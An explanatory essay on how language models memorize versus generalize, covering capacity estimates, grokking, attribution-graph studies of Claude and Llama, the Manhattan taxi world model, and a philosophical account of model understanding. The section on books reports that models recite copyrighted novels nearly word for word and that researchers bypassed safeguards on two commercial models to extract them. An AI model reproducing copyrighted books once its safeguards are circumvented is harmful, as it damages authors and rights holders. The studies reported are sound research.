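Memorization means retaining information about particular training examples, beyond the patterns they share with other text. A model's output often doesn't show whether this has happened. If a model correctly answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?", it may have seen the 31-digit number in training or worked it out.

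Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use compression to separate memorization from generalization, the learning of patterns that also work on new examples. A passage that a model predicts with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store with that model's help. If a model shortens a passage, it must contain some information about it. However, part of that information is knowledge of spelling, grammar and common facts, which any good model would have. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the model with a reference model, usually a stronger one trained on much more text:

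$$\text{memorization}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\ p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

If the reference model needs 150 bits to encode a passage and the tested model needs only 100, the tested model has memorized 50 bits of it. If the tested model needs 160 bits, the formula gives zero, because that model predicts the passage no better than general knowledge would.

### Why random strings give the capacity

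Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings to find the most a model can store. A program picked each token independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each 64-token string carried 704. Because nothing in one string helps to predict another, a model can't generalize from this data, and everything it learns about the strings is memorization.

The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. A model trained on few strings memorized all of them. As the researchers added more strings, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. Across model sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

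Each parameter took up 16 bits of computer memory in these experiments. Doubling that to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used almost none of the extra precision to store data.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter also depends on what a model has to learn and how often the training data repeats it. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) compares the figure with an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, which came from models trained on artificial facts. Those models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter, and stored only 1 after 100 exposures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Most passages in a language model's corpus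 occur far less often than that, so 3.6 bits is probably a high estimate.

### What happens when the text exceeds the capacity

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with deduplicated 64-token passages of web text, which, unlike random strings, have a lot in common. As the training set grew, memorization increased until the passages contained more information than the model could hold, then began to fall. The models' predictions on unseen text got worse as the data approached that limit and improved quickly beyond it. The researchers suggest that a model without room for each passage has to share information between passages, and that this sharing produces general patterns.

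The decline depends partly on the choice of reference. When the reference is a larger model, a passage counts as memorized only if the small model predicts it better than the larger one. A small model could remember a few details of a passage, predict the rest badly, and get a score of zero.

A separate test supports the finding. The researchers gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the rest. Models trained on very small datasets completed every training passage. Those trained on the largest datasets completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so their remaining successes came from good prediction.

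### Eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens

Morris and colleagues mention a version of Meta's Llama 3 that has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{10}\ \text{bits} \approx 3.6\ \text{gigabytes}$$

The size of the corpus in bytes depends on how tokens are stored. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) stores each token in two bytes, which is enough for a vocabulary of about 65,000. Text also compresses well, and a fair comparison should allow for that. In the paper's tests, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had a perplexity of 4.65 on unseen text from a mixed collection called the Pile. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and here it means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 4.65 equally likely tokens.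 Using the model to compress the text would reduce it to $\log_2 4.65$, or 2.2 bits per token. The table assumes that the Llama 3 corpus is about as predictable.

| How the corpus is stored | Size per token | Size of 15 trillion tokens | Multiple of the model's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-byte numbers | 16 bits | 30 terabytes | 8,300 |
| Figure given by Morris and colleagues | 3.7 bits | 7 terabytes | 1,900 |
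| Compressed with Llama 2 70B | 2.2 bits | 4.2 terabytes | 1,200 |

Morris and colleagues don't explain their figure of 7 terabytes, but it comes to less than half a byte per token, which is possible only if the text is compressed.

The model cannot contain its corpus on any of these assumptions. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has about one bit of capacity for every 520 tokens. That estimate comes from models hundreds of times smaller, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if all 16 bits of every parameter stored text perfectly, the model would hold 16 gigabytes, and the compressed corpus is 260 times that size.

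At 2.2 bits per token, 3.6 gigabytes could hold 13 billion tokens, or roughly 100,000 novels, if the model used its parameters for nothing else. That is less than 0.1 percent of the corpus, but it could include many of the passages people are most likely to ask about.

The gap is also much smaller for some newer models. If each of Kimi K2's trillion parameters stores as much as a parameter in the small test models, Kimi K2 could hold about a tenth of its compressed corpus. That may not be true, because Kimi K2 is a mixture of experts and Morris and colleagues tested a different design. Still, the argument from capacity is weaker for a model like this than for the Llama model.

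### Books that models can recite

Some models store long passages word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training. The researchers took overlapping 100-token passages from each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least 1 in 1,000, which requires the model to give each correct token a probability of about 87 percent on average.

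By this standard, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorized only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. When the researchers gave it the first few words of the opening chapter of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the book. It had memorized less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta.

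The number of parameters doesn't explain all of the variation between models. With a stricter threshold of 1 in 100, the passages that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized covered 91 percent of the *Harry Potter* book, compared with 25 percent for Llama 1 65B, which is almost the same size. Meta trained the newer model on far more text, which probably included more copies and quotations of the book. Morris and colleagues found that more training data reduced memorization, but they had removed duplicates from their data.

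Commercial chatbots can reproduce books too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report that Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 percent of the same *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word when they asked it to continue from the opening. Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 percent. After the researchers bypassed the safeguards on the other two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 percent and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4 percent. These are extreme cases. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorized, yet most of their attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less.

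Models memorize ordinary training text at low rates. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) found that Olmo 3, given the start of a document from its training data, produced the true next 50 tokens in 1.3 percent of attempts. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorize 0.1 to 10 percent of training passages, and notes that repetition makes memorization more likely. Larger models need fewer repetitions. In experiments reported in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), large models could memorize a sentence after seeing it once.

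Short matches can exaggerate these rates. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on passages from entries dated after its training. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.5 percent of the training passages and 1.8 percent of the new ones, which it could not have memorized, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary prediction. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, it did so for 0.74 percent of the training passages and almost none of the new ones.

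Morris and colleagues argue that producing a passage does not prove that a model memorized it. Cooper, Swanberg and their co-authors reply that it is good evidence when the model gives the passage a much higher probability than it gives similar text it has never seen. Using a later Dan Brown novel as the comparison text for *The Da Vinci Code*, they found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of the book. Only 12.3 percent would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, and the least probable passages that met the standard would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. A model can therefore store information about a passage it would never produce in practice, so counting the passages it produces underestimates how much it has stored.

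### A system that does look things up

Liu and colleagues built Infini-gram, a program that answers directly from its training text. It is an n-gram model with no fixed limit on sequence length. It finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus and predicts the next token from the tokens that followed that sequence there. A sorted index of every position in the corpus makes this fast. The text and index together take seven bytes per token, or 35 terabytes for the full 5 trillion tokens.

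The researchers measured Infini-gram's accuracy with a smaller index of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped with the test text. It predicted the next token correctly 47 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for a model limited to five-token sequences. When it found a match of at least 15 tokens, it was right more than 75 percent of the time. But the median match was only six tokens long, so even a short stretch of new text usually has no exact match in the corpus.

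A program can predict ordinary writing with 47 percent accuracy by copying. Infini-gram is good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases and names. It is poor at recalling facts, for example when it has to produce the first token of a name, probably because the matching words contain too little of the context.

Infini-gram's mistakes can also be extreme. For more than half of the test tokens, the corpus contained only one continuation of the matching words, so Infini-gram gave that continuation a probability of 100 percent. It was wrong in a quarter of these cases, which means it gave zero probability to at least one in eight of the actual tokens. When the researchers combined it with a neural model to generate text, it sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens and made the text digress.

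Adding infini-gram with an index of 1.8 trillion tokens lowered the perplexity of Llama 2 13B from 5.43 to 4.42, better than the 4.65 of the 70-billion-parameter model on its own. Lookup can thus replace some parameters when the goal is to predict text. Looking things up in the Pile also lowered the perplexity of GPT-J, an older model trained on that same text, from 6.51 to 5.85. Lookup would have added little if GPT-J had already contained a usable copy of the Pile.

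### From a memorized table to a procedure

A network can also start by memorizing answers and later learn to compute them. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of simple mathematical operations, leaving out part of each table for testing. Some networks learned all their training examples while still scoring no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, with no new data, they began to answer the rest correctly. The researchers named this delayed generalization grokking.

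Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. Their task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 past a full turn. There are 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113), and the single-layer network trained on 30 percent of them, about 3,830. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 percent.

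By then the network was adding angles. It represents each number $a$ as a position on a circle, at the angle

$$\frac{2\pi k a}{113}$$

where $k$ is a whole number that sets how far around the circle each step goes. With $k = 14$, the number 100 is at about 140 degrees and 50 is at 70 degrees. Their sum is 210 degrees, which is also the position of 37. The network stores each angle as its sine and cosine, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

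$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

One circle is not enough, because several numbers can be close together on it. With $k = 14$, the wrong answer 45 is only about 3 degrees from 37. The network therefore uses five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and scores each possible answer $c$ roughly as

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k (a + b - c)}{113}\right)$$

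The correct answer, 37, matches the target angle on every circle, so each cosine is 1. If all the circles count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only 1.4, because the two numbers are far apart on some of the other circles.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network. Removing any one of the five circles' contributions from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while keeping only those contributions reduced the loss by 70 percent. Replacing the activity of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple formulas based on sines and cosines did not change its accuracy.

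These tests also showed that the procedure developed gradually, before the network became accurate on new sums. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized answers without using the circles. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied more and more on the circles, even for sums it had already memorized, but its accuracy on new sums hardly changed. The network then lost its memorized answers, and its accuracy on new sums rose sharply.

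The network's training data and number of parameters stayed the same throughout, and it answered the training sums correctly both before and after the change. Testing it only on those sums would not have shown whether it had memorized a table or learned a method of addition. Training compute increased about tenfold between the end of memorization and the end of the change, but the amount of compute would not have shown which method the network was using either.

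Networks can also get the sums right with a different method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which different training settings led networks to learn another circuit, which researchers called "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" that Nanda and colleagues found.

### Why a network stops memorizing

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which continually pushes parameters towards zero during training. Weight decay favors the circles because they solve the task with smaller parameters than the memorized answers need. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks never grokked.

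Lack of space does not explain the change here. Each answer carries about 6.8 bits, so the 3,830 training answers contain about 26,000 bits. Judging by its published dimensions, the network has roughly 226,000 parameters. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, well below the estimates above, it could hold about 180,000 bits. Morris and colleagues saw generalization begin when a model reached its capacity, but this network lost its memorized answers when it was far from full.

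In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer networks of many sizes on half of a modular division table, repeating each experiment ten times. In their setup, networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, memorizing the training half of the table modulo 113 would take about 55,000 parameters. Slightly smaller networks still learned the table almost perfectly, including the half they had not seen, so they must have learned something more compact than a list of answers.

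Somewhat larger networks had enough room to memorize, but they too generalized without a delay. Only beyond a certain size did networks consistently grok, memorizing first and generalizing later. Song and Ye attribute this to large networks memorizing faster than they learn the rule. They measured how long each network took to learn the division rule and how long it took to memorize random answers containing the same amount of information. Extra parameters sped up both, but memorization more. Grokking began near the size at which memorization became faster. Across ten prime numbers, the predicted and observed sizes rose together almost perfectly, although the observed size was typically about a third smaller than predicted.

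Their formulas also predicted that for primes above about 168, no network of any size would grok consistently. The researchers found exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

In these experiments, larger networks were more likely to memorize first but could still learn the rule later. The exact thresholds may not carry over to language models. Nanda's network was trained on each sum about 14,000 times before the change was complete, and it had only one task to learn. A language model is trained on most passages far fewer times and learns many tasks at once, so it may memorize the answers to some questions while computing the answers to others.

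## What happens inside a model when it answers

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability trace a model's computation from the words of the question to the next token to find out whether the model stored the answer or worked it out. With access to the model's parameters, they can read every number in a forward pass, but the numbers are hard to interpret because there are billions of them and nobody assigned them meanings.

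### Tracing a computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that their company, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They learned little from looking at single neurons, the units inside a feed-forward network, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. This apparently happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

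Researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something, such as a disease or a city. They trained a second network to imitate the feed-forward parts of Claude. This network has 30 million units, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the units each respond to one recognizable thing. Researchers label a unit by reading the passages that activate it.

The researchers call this second network a replacement model. In it, they can calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the activity of later ones. They draw the result as an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to one token, with lines showing the influence of one feature on another. They remove the features that contributed little and manually group those with related meanings. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a procedure.

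The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains that the graph shows the steps of the replacement model, which only approximates the original. Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it on Claude itself by suppressing a group of features and checking whether the answer changes as expected from the graph.

For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has a path from Dallas to Texas, and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also has a direct line from Dallas to Austin, so a memorized association and a two-step inference both contribute to the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a stored link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced.

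Such interventions matter because a feature can be just a by-product of the computation. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. This feature does at least influence what the model writes. When researchers forced it to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. That result shows more than a correlation with the bridge, which a skeptic could expect to find in any good predictor of text.

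### A question about a patient

Lindsey and colleagues described a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku: a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly elevated liver enzymes. They then had the model choose one other symptom to ask her about. Its most probable answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

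In the graph, the main path from the prompt to "visual disturbances" went through features for preeclampsia, a word that does not appear in the prompt. Texts about pregnancy and high blood pressure often mention vision problems, so Claude could have reached this answer from word statistics alone, but the graph would then have connected the prompt's words directly to it. The pregnancy features contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by those for blood pressure, and the other symptoms contributed less. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms of the disease, including the two that Claude favored. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, the main alternative diagnosis, were also active.

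When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its other symptoms became inactive, and Claude's top answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders. This result is more informative than a breakdown would have been, because Claude still asked a sensible question about the other diagnosis.

The researchers chose this textbook case because its graph was clear. Another of their cases is harder to interpret. A 45-year-old man has become tired and breathless over a month, and his ankles swell by the end of the day. Claude suggested asking about chest pain, which is a good way to tell heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. But the features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from the man's symptoms, and the researchers could not tell whether Claude was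 comparing the two diagnoses. They concluded that many rules of thumb contribute to such answers in parallel, some medically sounder than others.

### How models add

Methods of addition are easier to judge than methods of diagnosis, because every sum has one right answer and most people know a procedure that always finds it.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One path adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The last-digit path uses a memorized table of one-digit sums, which needs only 100 entries, while a table of all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000.

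The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts without a plus sign. In a list of astronomical measurements, one period started at minute 6, and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so Claude had to predict an end at minute 45. In a reference list, Claude had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, Claude's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, which would not have happened if it had been reciting a memorized citation.

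When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described a different method, the schoolbook one of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before, so Claude had not used the method it described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately, through whatever adjustments made its answers more accurate. Asking Claude how it did a sum reveals little about its method, although the same question usually works with a pupil.

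Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a more fragmented method in four other models, mainly Llama 3 8B. Each of the most important neurons responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and makes the answers that fit it slightly more probable. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to patterns such as the first number being even. No single neuron determines the answer, but together they make 158 the most probable. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

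Researchers studying how Llama does arithmetic examined the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers for each of the four basic operations, and matched 91 percent of them to a type of rule. Switching off all the neurons for one type lowered accuracy on problems where the rule applied from 95 percent to an average of 66 percent. No single rule was essential, because other rules supported the same answer. The problems Llama got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, but these neurons added less to the probability of the correct answer.

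Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a tidier method in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative. Asked a question such as "What month is six months after August?", the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The researchers had thought it might instead move around a circle, much as small networks trained on modular addition do, because it represents the months as positions on a circle.

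Much of the addition happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the neurons there. Llama uses the same neurons for plain sums and for sums involving months, weekdays and hours. They work in groups, and each group tracks the sum on a circle with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 positions. The circle with 2 positions records whether the sum is odd or even, and the circle with 10 records the sum's last digit. These sizes suit decimal numbers, not months or weekdays. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead reduced it only to 86 percent.

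The researchers also copied part of the model's internal state from a question about months into an unrelated sum. In more than 60 percent of cases, Llama then gave the total from the month question, such as 14, or that total plus 100. It never answered with a month. When they repeated this with month questions that Llama had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the correct total (here 30) appeared in 63 percent of attempts. In those cases, Llama had added correctly and then failed to convert the total to a month, which no one could have known from the wrong answer alone.

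The two accounts of Llama differ less than they seem to. One of the 28 neurons responds only when both numbers are even. Nikankin and colleagues would call that a heuristic, while Feucht and colleagues describe it as part of the circle with 2 positions. Whether such neurons form a procedure or a collection of heuristics depends on how reliably they combine. The teams also tested different problems. *Arithmetic in the Wild* used numbers up to 100 in its plain sums, while *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* used numbers up to 1,000 and included multiplication and division. The 28 neurons are not the whole calculation, since the other layers remained active in those tests. Neither team found a stored list of complete sums or the schoolbook method.

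### The Manhattan taxi model

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models only on taxi directions. Each example gave a starting point in Manhattan, a destination, and a series of turns such as north, northeast and east. The researchers wanted to know whether the models, which never saw a map, had learned how the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets connect.

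The models' next turn was legal almost 100 percent of the time, meaning that a street ran in that direction. Vafa and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence, and use a variant of Connect Four to show why. Two players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

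The researchers therefore devised stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from both. The best model, which had learned from random routes, treated such routes differently about half the time. The researchers also drew a map from the routes it produced. The map contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass above neighboring streets. Random errors did not explain this, because when the researchers added them at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

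In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a map inside the model trained on random routes. They averaged the model's internal states over all the moments when the taxi was at a given intersection, then subtracted the overall average to get a feature for that intersection. For 99.6 percent of intersections, these features identified the taxi's position with at least 90 percent accuracy on new rides.

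To check that the model uses these features, the researchers weakened the one for the taxi's actual location and added the one for a different intersection, one turn from the destination. In 93 percent of 200 test scenes, the model then chose the right turn for the new location. When they added features for random intersections instead, it chose that turn in only 8 percent. The model's internal states also let the researchers predict with 89 percent accuracy where a turn would lead. A separate feature records the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

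Beckmann and colleagues traced the mistakes to how the model represents the taxi's position on this map. It packs features for more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its vectors, so the features overlap. This is usually harmless, because intersections with similar features tend to allow the same turns. But late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the taxi's position weakens, and the feature for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. The model may then choose a turn that exists at that intersection but not where the taxi is. Such situations make up about 0.1 percent of the training data and 5.4 percent of the researchers' version of the map-drawing test.

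The researchers also examined 146 of the route pairs that should allow the same continuations. The model had located both routes in each pair at the correct intersection, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they strengthened the correct position after every turn, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. With forced detours, the share of successful rides rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent.

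So it was a mistake to infer from this model's bad routes that it had no map. But more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed after the repair, so a weak position signal may not be the only problem. Vafa and colleagues also appear to have been right about their other two models, which learned from shortest routes. The table's figures on training and detours come from their paper, and those on intersections and streets from Beckmann and colleagues. In the detour test, the researchers replaced three-quarters of the model's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely.

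| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with simulated traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Valid routes despite detours | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| Intersections identified reliably | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Streets recovered | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |

The first model found the true shortest route on 97 percent of new trips, although it had nothing like a complete map. A passenger would have noticed nothing wrong until a road was closed. The second model had 14 times as much training data and 17 times as many parameters, but its map was hardly better. Beckmann and colleagues attribute the success of the model trained on random routes to those routes, although it also had the most data. Its number of parameters doesn't explain its success, because another model trained on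 random routes, with only about 85 million parameters judging by its dimensions, identified the intersections just as well and made fewer illegal turns.

The two teams also ask different questions. Vafa and colleagues judge a model by its output, so it has recovered the map only if it accepts all valid routes and no others. The model trained on random routes still fails that test. The test is the relevant one for someone who only wants directions, but someone who wants to repair the model needs to know that its map is mostly sound and that the problem is in its tracking of position.

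### When to trust an answer

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) draws on cases like these to develop a general account of what it means for a model to understand something. It begins with a doctor who has asked a model about a puzzling patient and must decide whether to trust its diagnosis.

The deflationist description of a model, that it only multiplies matrices and matches patterns, doesn't help a doctor decide whether to trust its diagnosis, because it applies equally to good and ridiculous diagnoses. A score of 95 percent on a medical test isn't enough either, because a model can do well by using shortcuts. For example, a version of GPT-2 trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones relied partly on the actors' names. The doctor could consider only the model's record on similar patients, but which patients are similar depends on what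 is wrong with this one, which she is still trying to find out.

She therefore needs to know something about the process that will still hold in a new case. She might ask whether the diagnosis depends on the causes of the disease, whether it stays the same when irrelevant details of the description change, or whether it is consistent with the model's answers about treatment. Philosophers use these same criteria to define understanding, as Queloz and Beckmann note. Their "reintroduction argument" is that anyone who avoids the word but still tries to separate trustworthy from untrustworthy answers will end up with much the same concept under another name.

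Their definition relies on what they call sound circuitry, meaning features and circuits that the computation uses and whose relations roughly match the relations in the subject that matter for the task. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case if such circuitry is present, the case activates it in the right way, and it controls the answer. The taxi model trained on shortest routes fails because it has no adequate map. The one trained on random routes has a map but sometimes applies it to the wrong location. Some models have a circuit that evaluates an argument by its logical form, but this circuit doesn't always control the answer, because circuits that respond to how plausible the content is can outweigh it. These models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd.

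Understanding in this sense has depth and what Queloz and Beckmann call hold. Depth is how accurate and general the circuitry is, and hold is how reliably the model uses it to determine the answer. Patchy results could come from shallow understanding that a model always applies or from deep understanding that it often fails to apply. More pretraining might deepen shallow understanding, while post-training might be enough to improve hold.

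The word "polyphonic" in the title refers to the many mechanisms of uneven quality that contribute to each answer. The paper compares a model to a jury whose members change every day and know the case only from the notes on the table. In people, the abilities that go with understanding usually occur together. Someone who can explain a procedure can generally carry it out, and their explanation matches how they do it. Models more often have one of these abilities without the others. Claude's account of its addition is one example, and GPT-4o has explained a rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to follow it.

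Queloz and Beckmann therefore warn against two mistakes in interpreting what researchers find inside a model. One, which they call the localisation fallacy, is to conclude that a model does not understand a case because a sound circuit identified for the task is inactive in that case. A different circuit may be performing the task instead. Searches of GPT-2 have found several circuits with little overlap, each sufficient for the same task.

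The heuristic exclusion fallacy is concluding that a model does not understand what it is doing because a rule of thumb contributes to its answer. When Claude adds 36 and 59, its estimate of "near 92" would be a bad method by itself, but combined with the last digit it gives the exact answer. Using the estimate therefore doesn't rule out understanding. This makes the definition harder to apply, though, because Llama's bag of heuristics also combines partial rules, and the combination sometimes fails. Queloz and Beckmann treat soundness as a matter of degree, so a method like this can be sound enough for one purpose and not for another.

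### Incomplete graphs and small models

The doctor cannot yet check whether these conditions hold. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples from among these successes. Even the graphs for the successful prompts capture only a small part of what happens in the model. They include error nodes, which nobody can interpret, for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model moved information from one word and not another. In a French example about the opposite of "small", a crucial step seems to have taken place in the attention heads, where the method cannot detect it.

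Tests on the original model make up for some of this. If suppressing the preeclampsia features changes Claude's question in the predicted way, those features matter, however incomplete the graph is. A test that finds no effect is much less informative, since the graph may have missed the mechanism or another circuit may have taken over. Positive results also need some caution, because researchers often have to push features well beyond their normal range. Lindsey and colleagues needed six times the normal activity to make Claude give a synonym instead of an antonym, and Feucht and colleagues used a factor of ten to change Llama's sums.

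Queloz and Beckmann reply that nobody has to reconstruct a whole model to judge how it handles one type of task. They recommend that researchers who can't look inside a model try unfamiliar cases and change details of the wording that should not matter. This is sensible advice, but the doctor must still rely on test results, which by their own argument cannot give her enough information about a new case. So far, they have explained what she needs to know better than how she can find it out.

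Most of the evidence also comes from models far smaller than today's best. Queloz and Beckmann treat the small models as proof that sound circuitry can form, and argue that larger ones should be at least as good at forming it, partly because Huang and colleagues found that larger models have room to learn rare tasks. There is also some direct evidence from larger models. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does, especially between languages with different alphabets. Nikankin and colleagues report similar results for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* locates most of the medical processing in another 70-billion-parameter Llama in the first half of its layers, but this does not explain how the model does that processing. According to Neuronpedia,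 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organizations have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

Longer answers may be a bigger obstacle to tracing a model's computation than larger models. An attribution graph covers only a single token, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher needs one to two hours to understand one broadly. At an hour each, the graphs for a 10,000-token chain of thought would take one person about five years of full-time work.

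### Whether sound circuitry is understanding

The simplest deflationary view, that a model only tallies which words follow which, cannot explain why Claude asked about a different disease when researchers suppressed one diagnosis, or why the taxi model gave a turn that was correct for a place the taxi had not reached. But a deflationist can still argue that many answers come from shortcuts, which the researchers also found alongside the better procedures.

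The preeclampsia experiment is the kind Titus recommended. It shows that certain states cause Claude's answer, but she could still ask what those states are about. Some respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia" and others to discussions of the disease, so they might track how people write about the illness rather than the illness itself. The same doubt applies to the taxi model. Beckmann and colleagues could read the latitude and longitude of intersections from its features almost perfectly, although its training data contained only labels and turns. They did not show that the model uses these coordinates. Even if it does, an accurate match will not satisfy someone who thinks that meaning requires contact with actual streets.

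Searle could accept every result described here without conceding that the model understands, since he argued that no program is enough for understanding, and a circuit is part of a program.

Another objection to the reintroduction argument is that doctors ask similar questions about blood tests. They want to know whether a test responds to the disease or to something that often accompanies it, and whether it will work for an unusual patient, but they don't conclude that the test understands anything. Queloz and Beckmann argue that non-cognitive language is too coarse for systems as sophisticated as current models. But a deflationist could adopt all their conditions and speak of reliable circuitry instead of understanding. The two sides would then agree about when to trust a model and disagree only about whether to call the result understanding.

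A pocket calculator seems to meet the definition of understanding when it comes to addition, at least if ordinary electronics count as circuitry. Its internal states correspond to numbers, pressing the keys activates the correct states, and those states control what appears on the display. Queloz and Beckmann could accept this and say that the calculator's understanding is extremely narrow. Many people would instead conclude that understanding requires more, such as being able to explain the procedure or notice a mistake.

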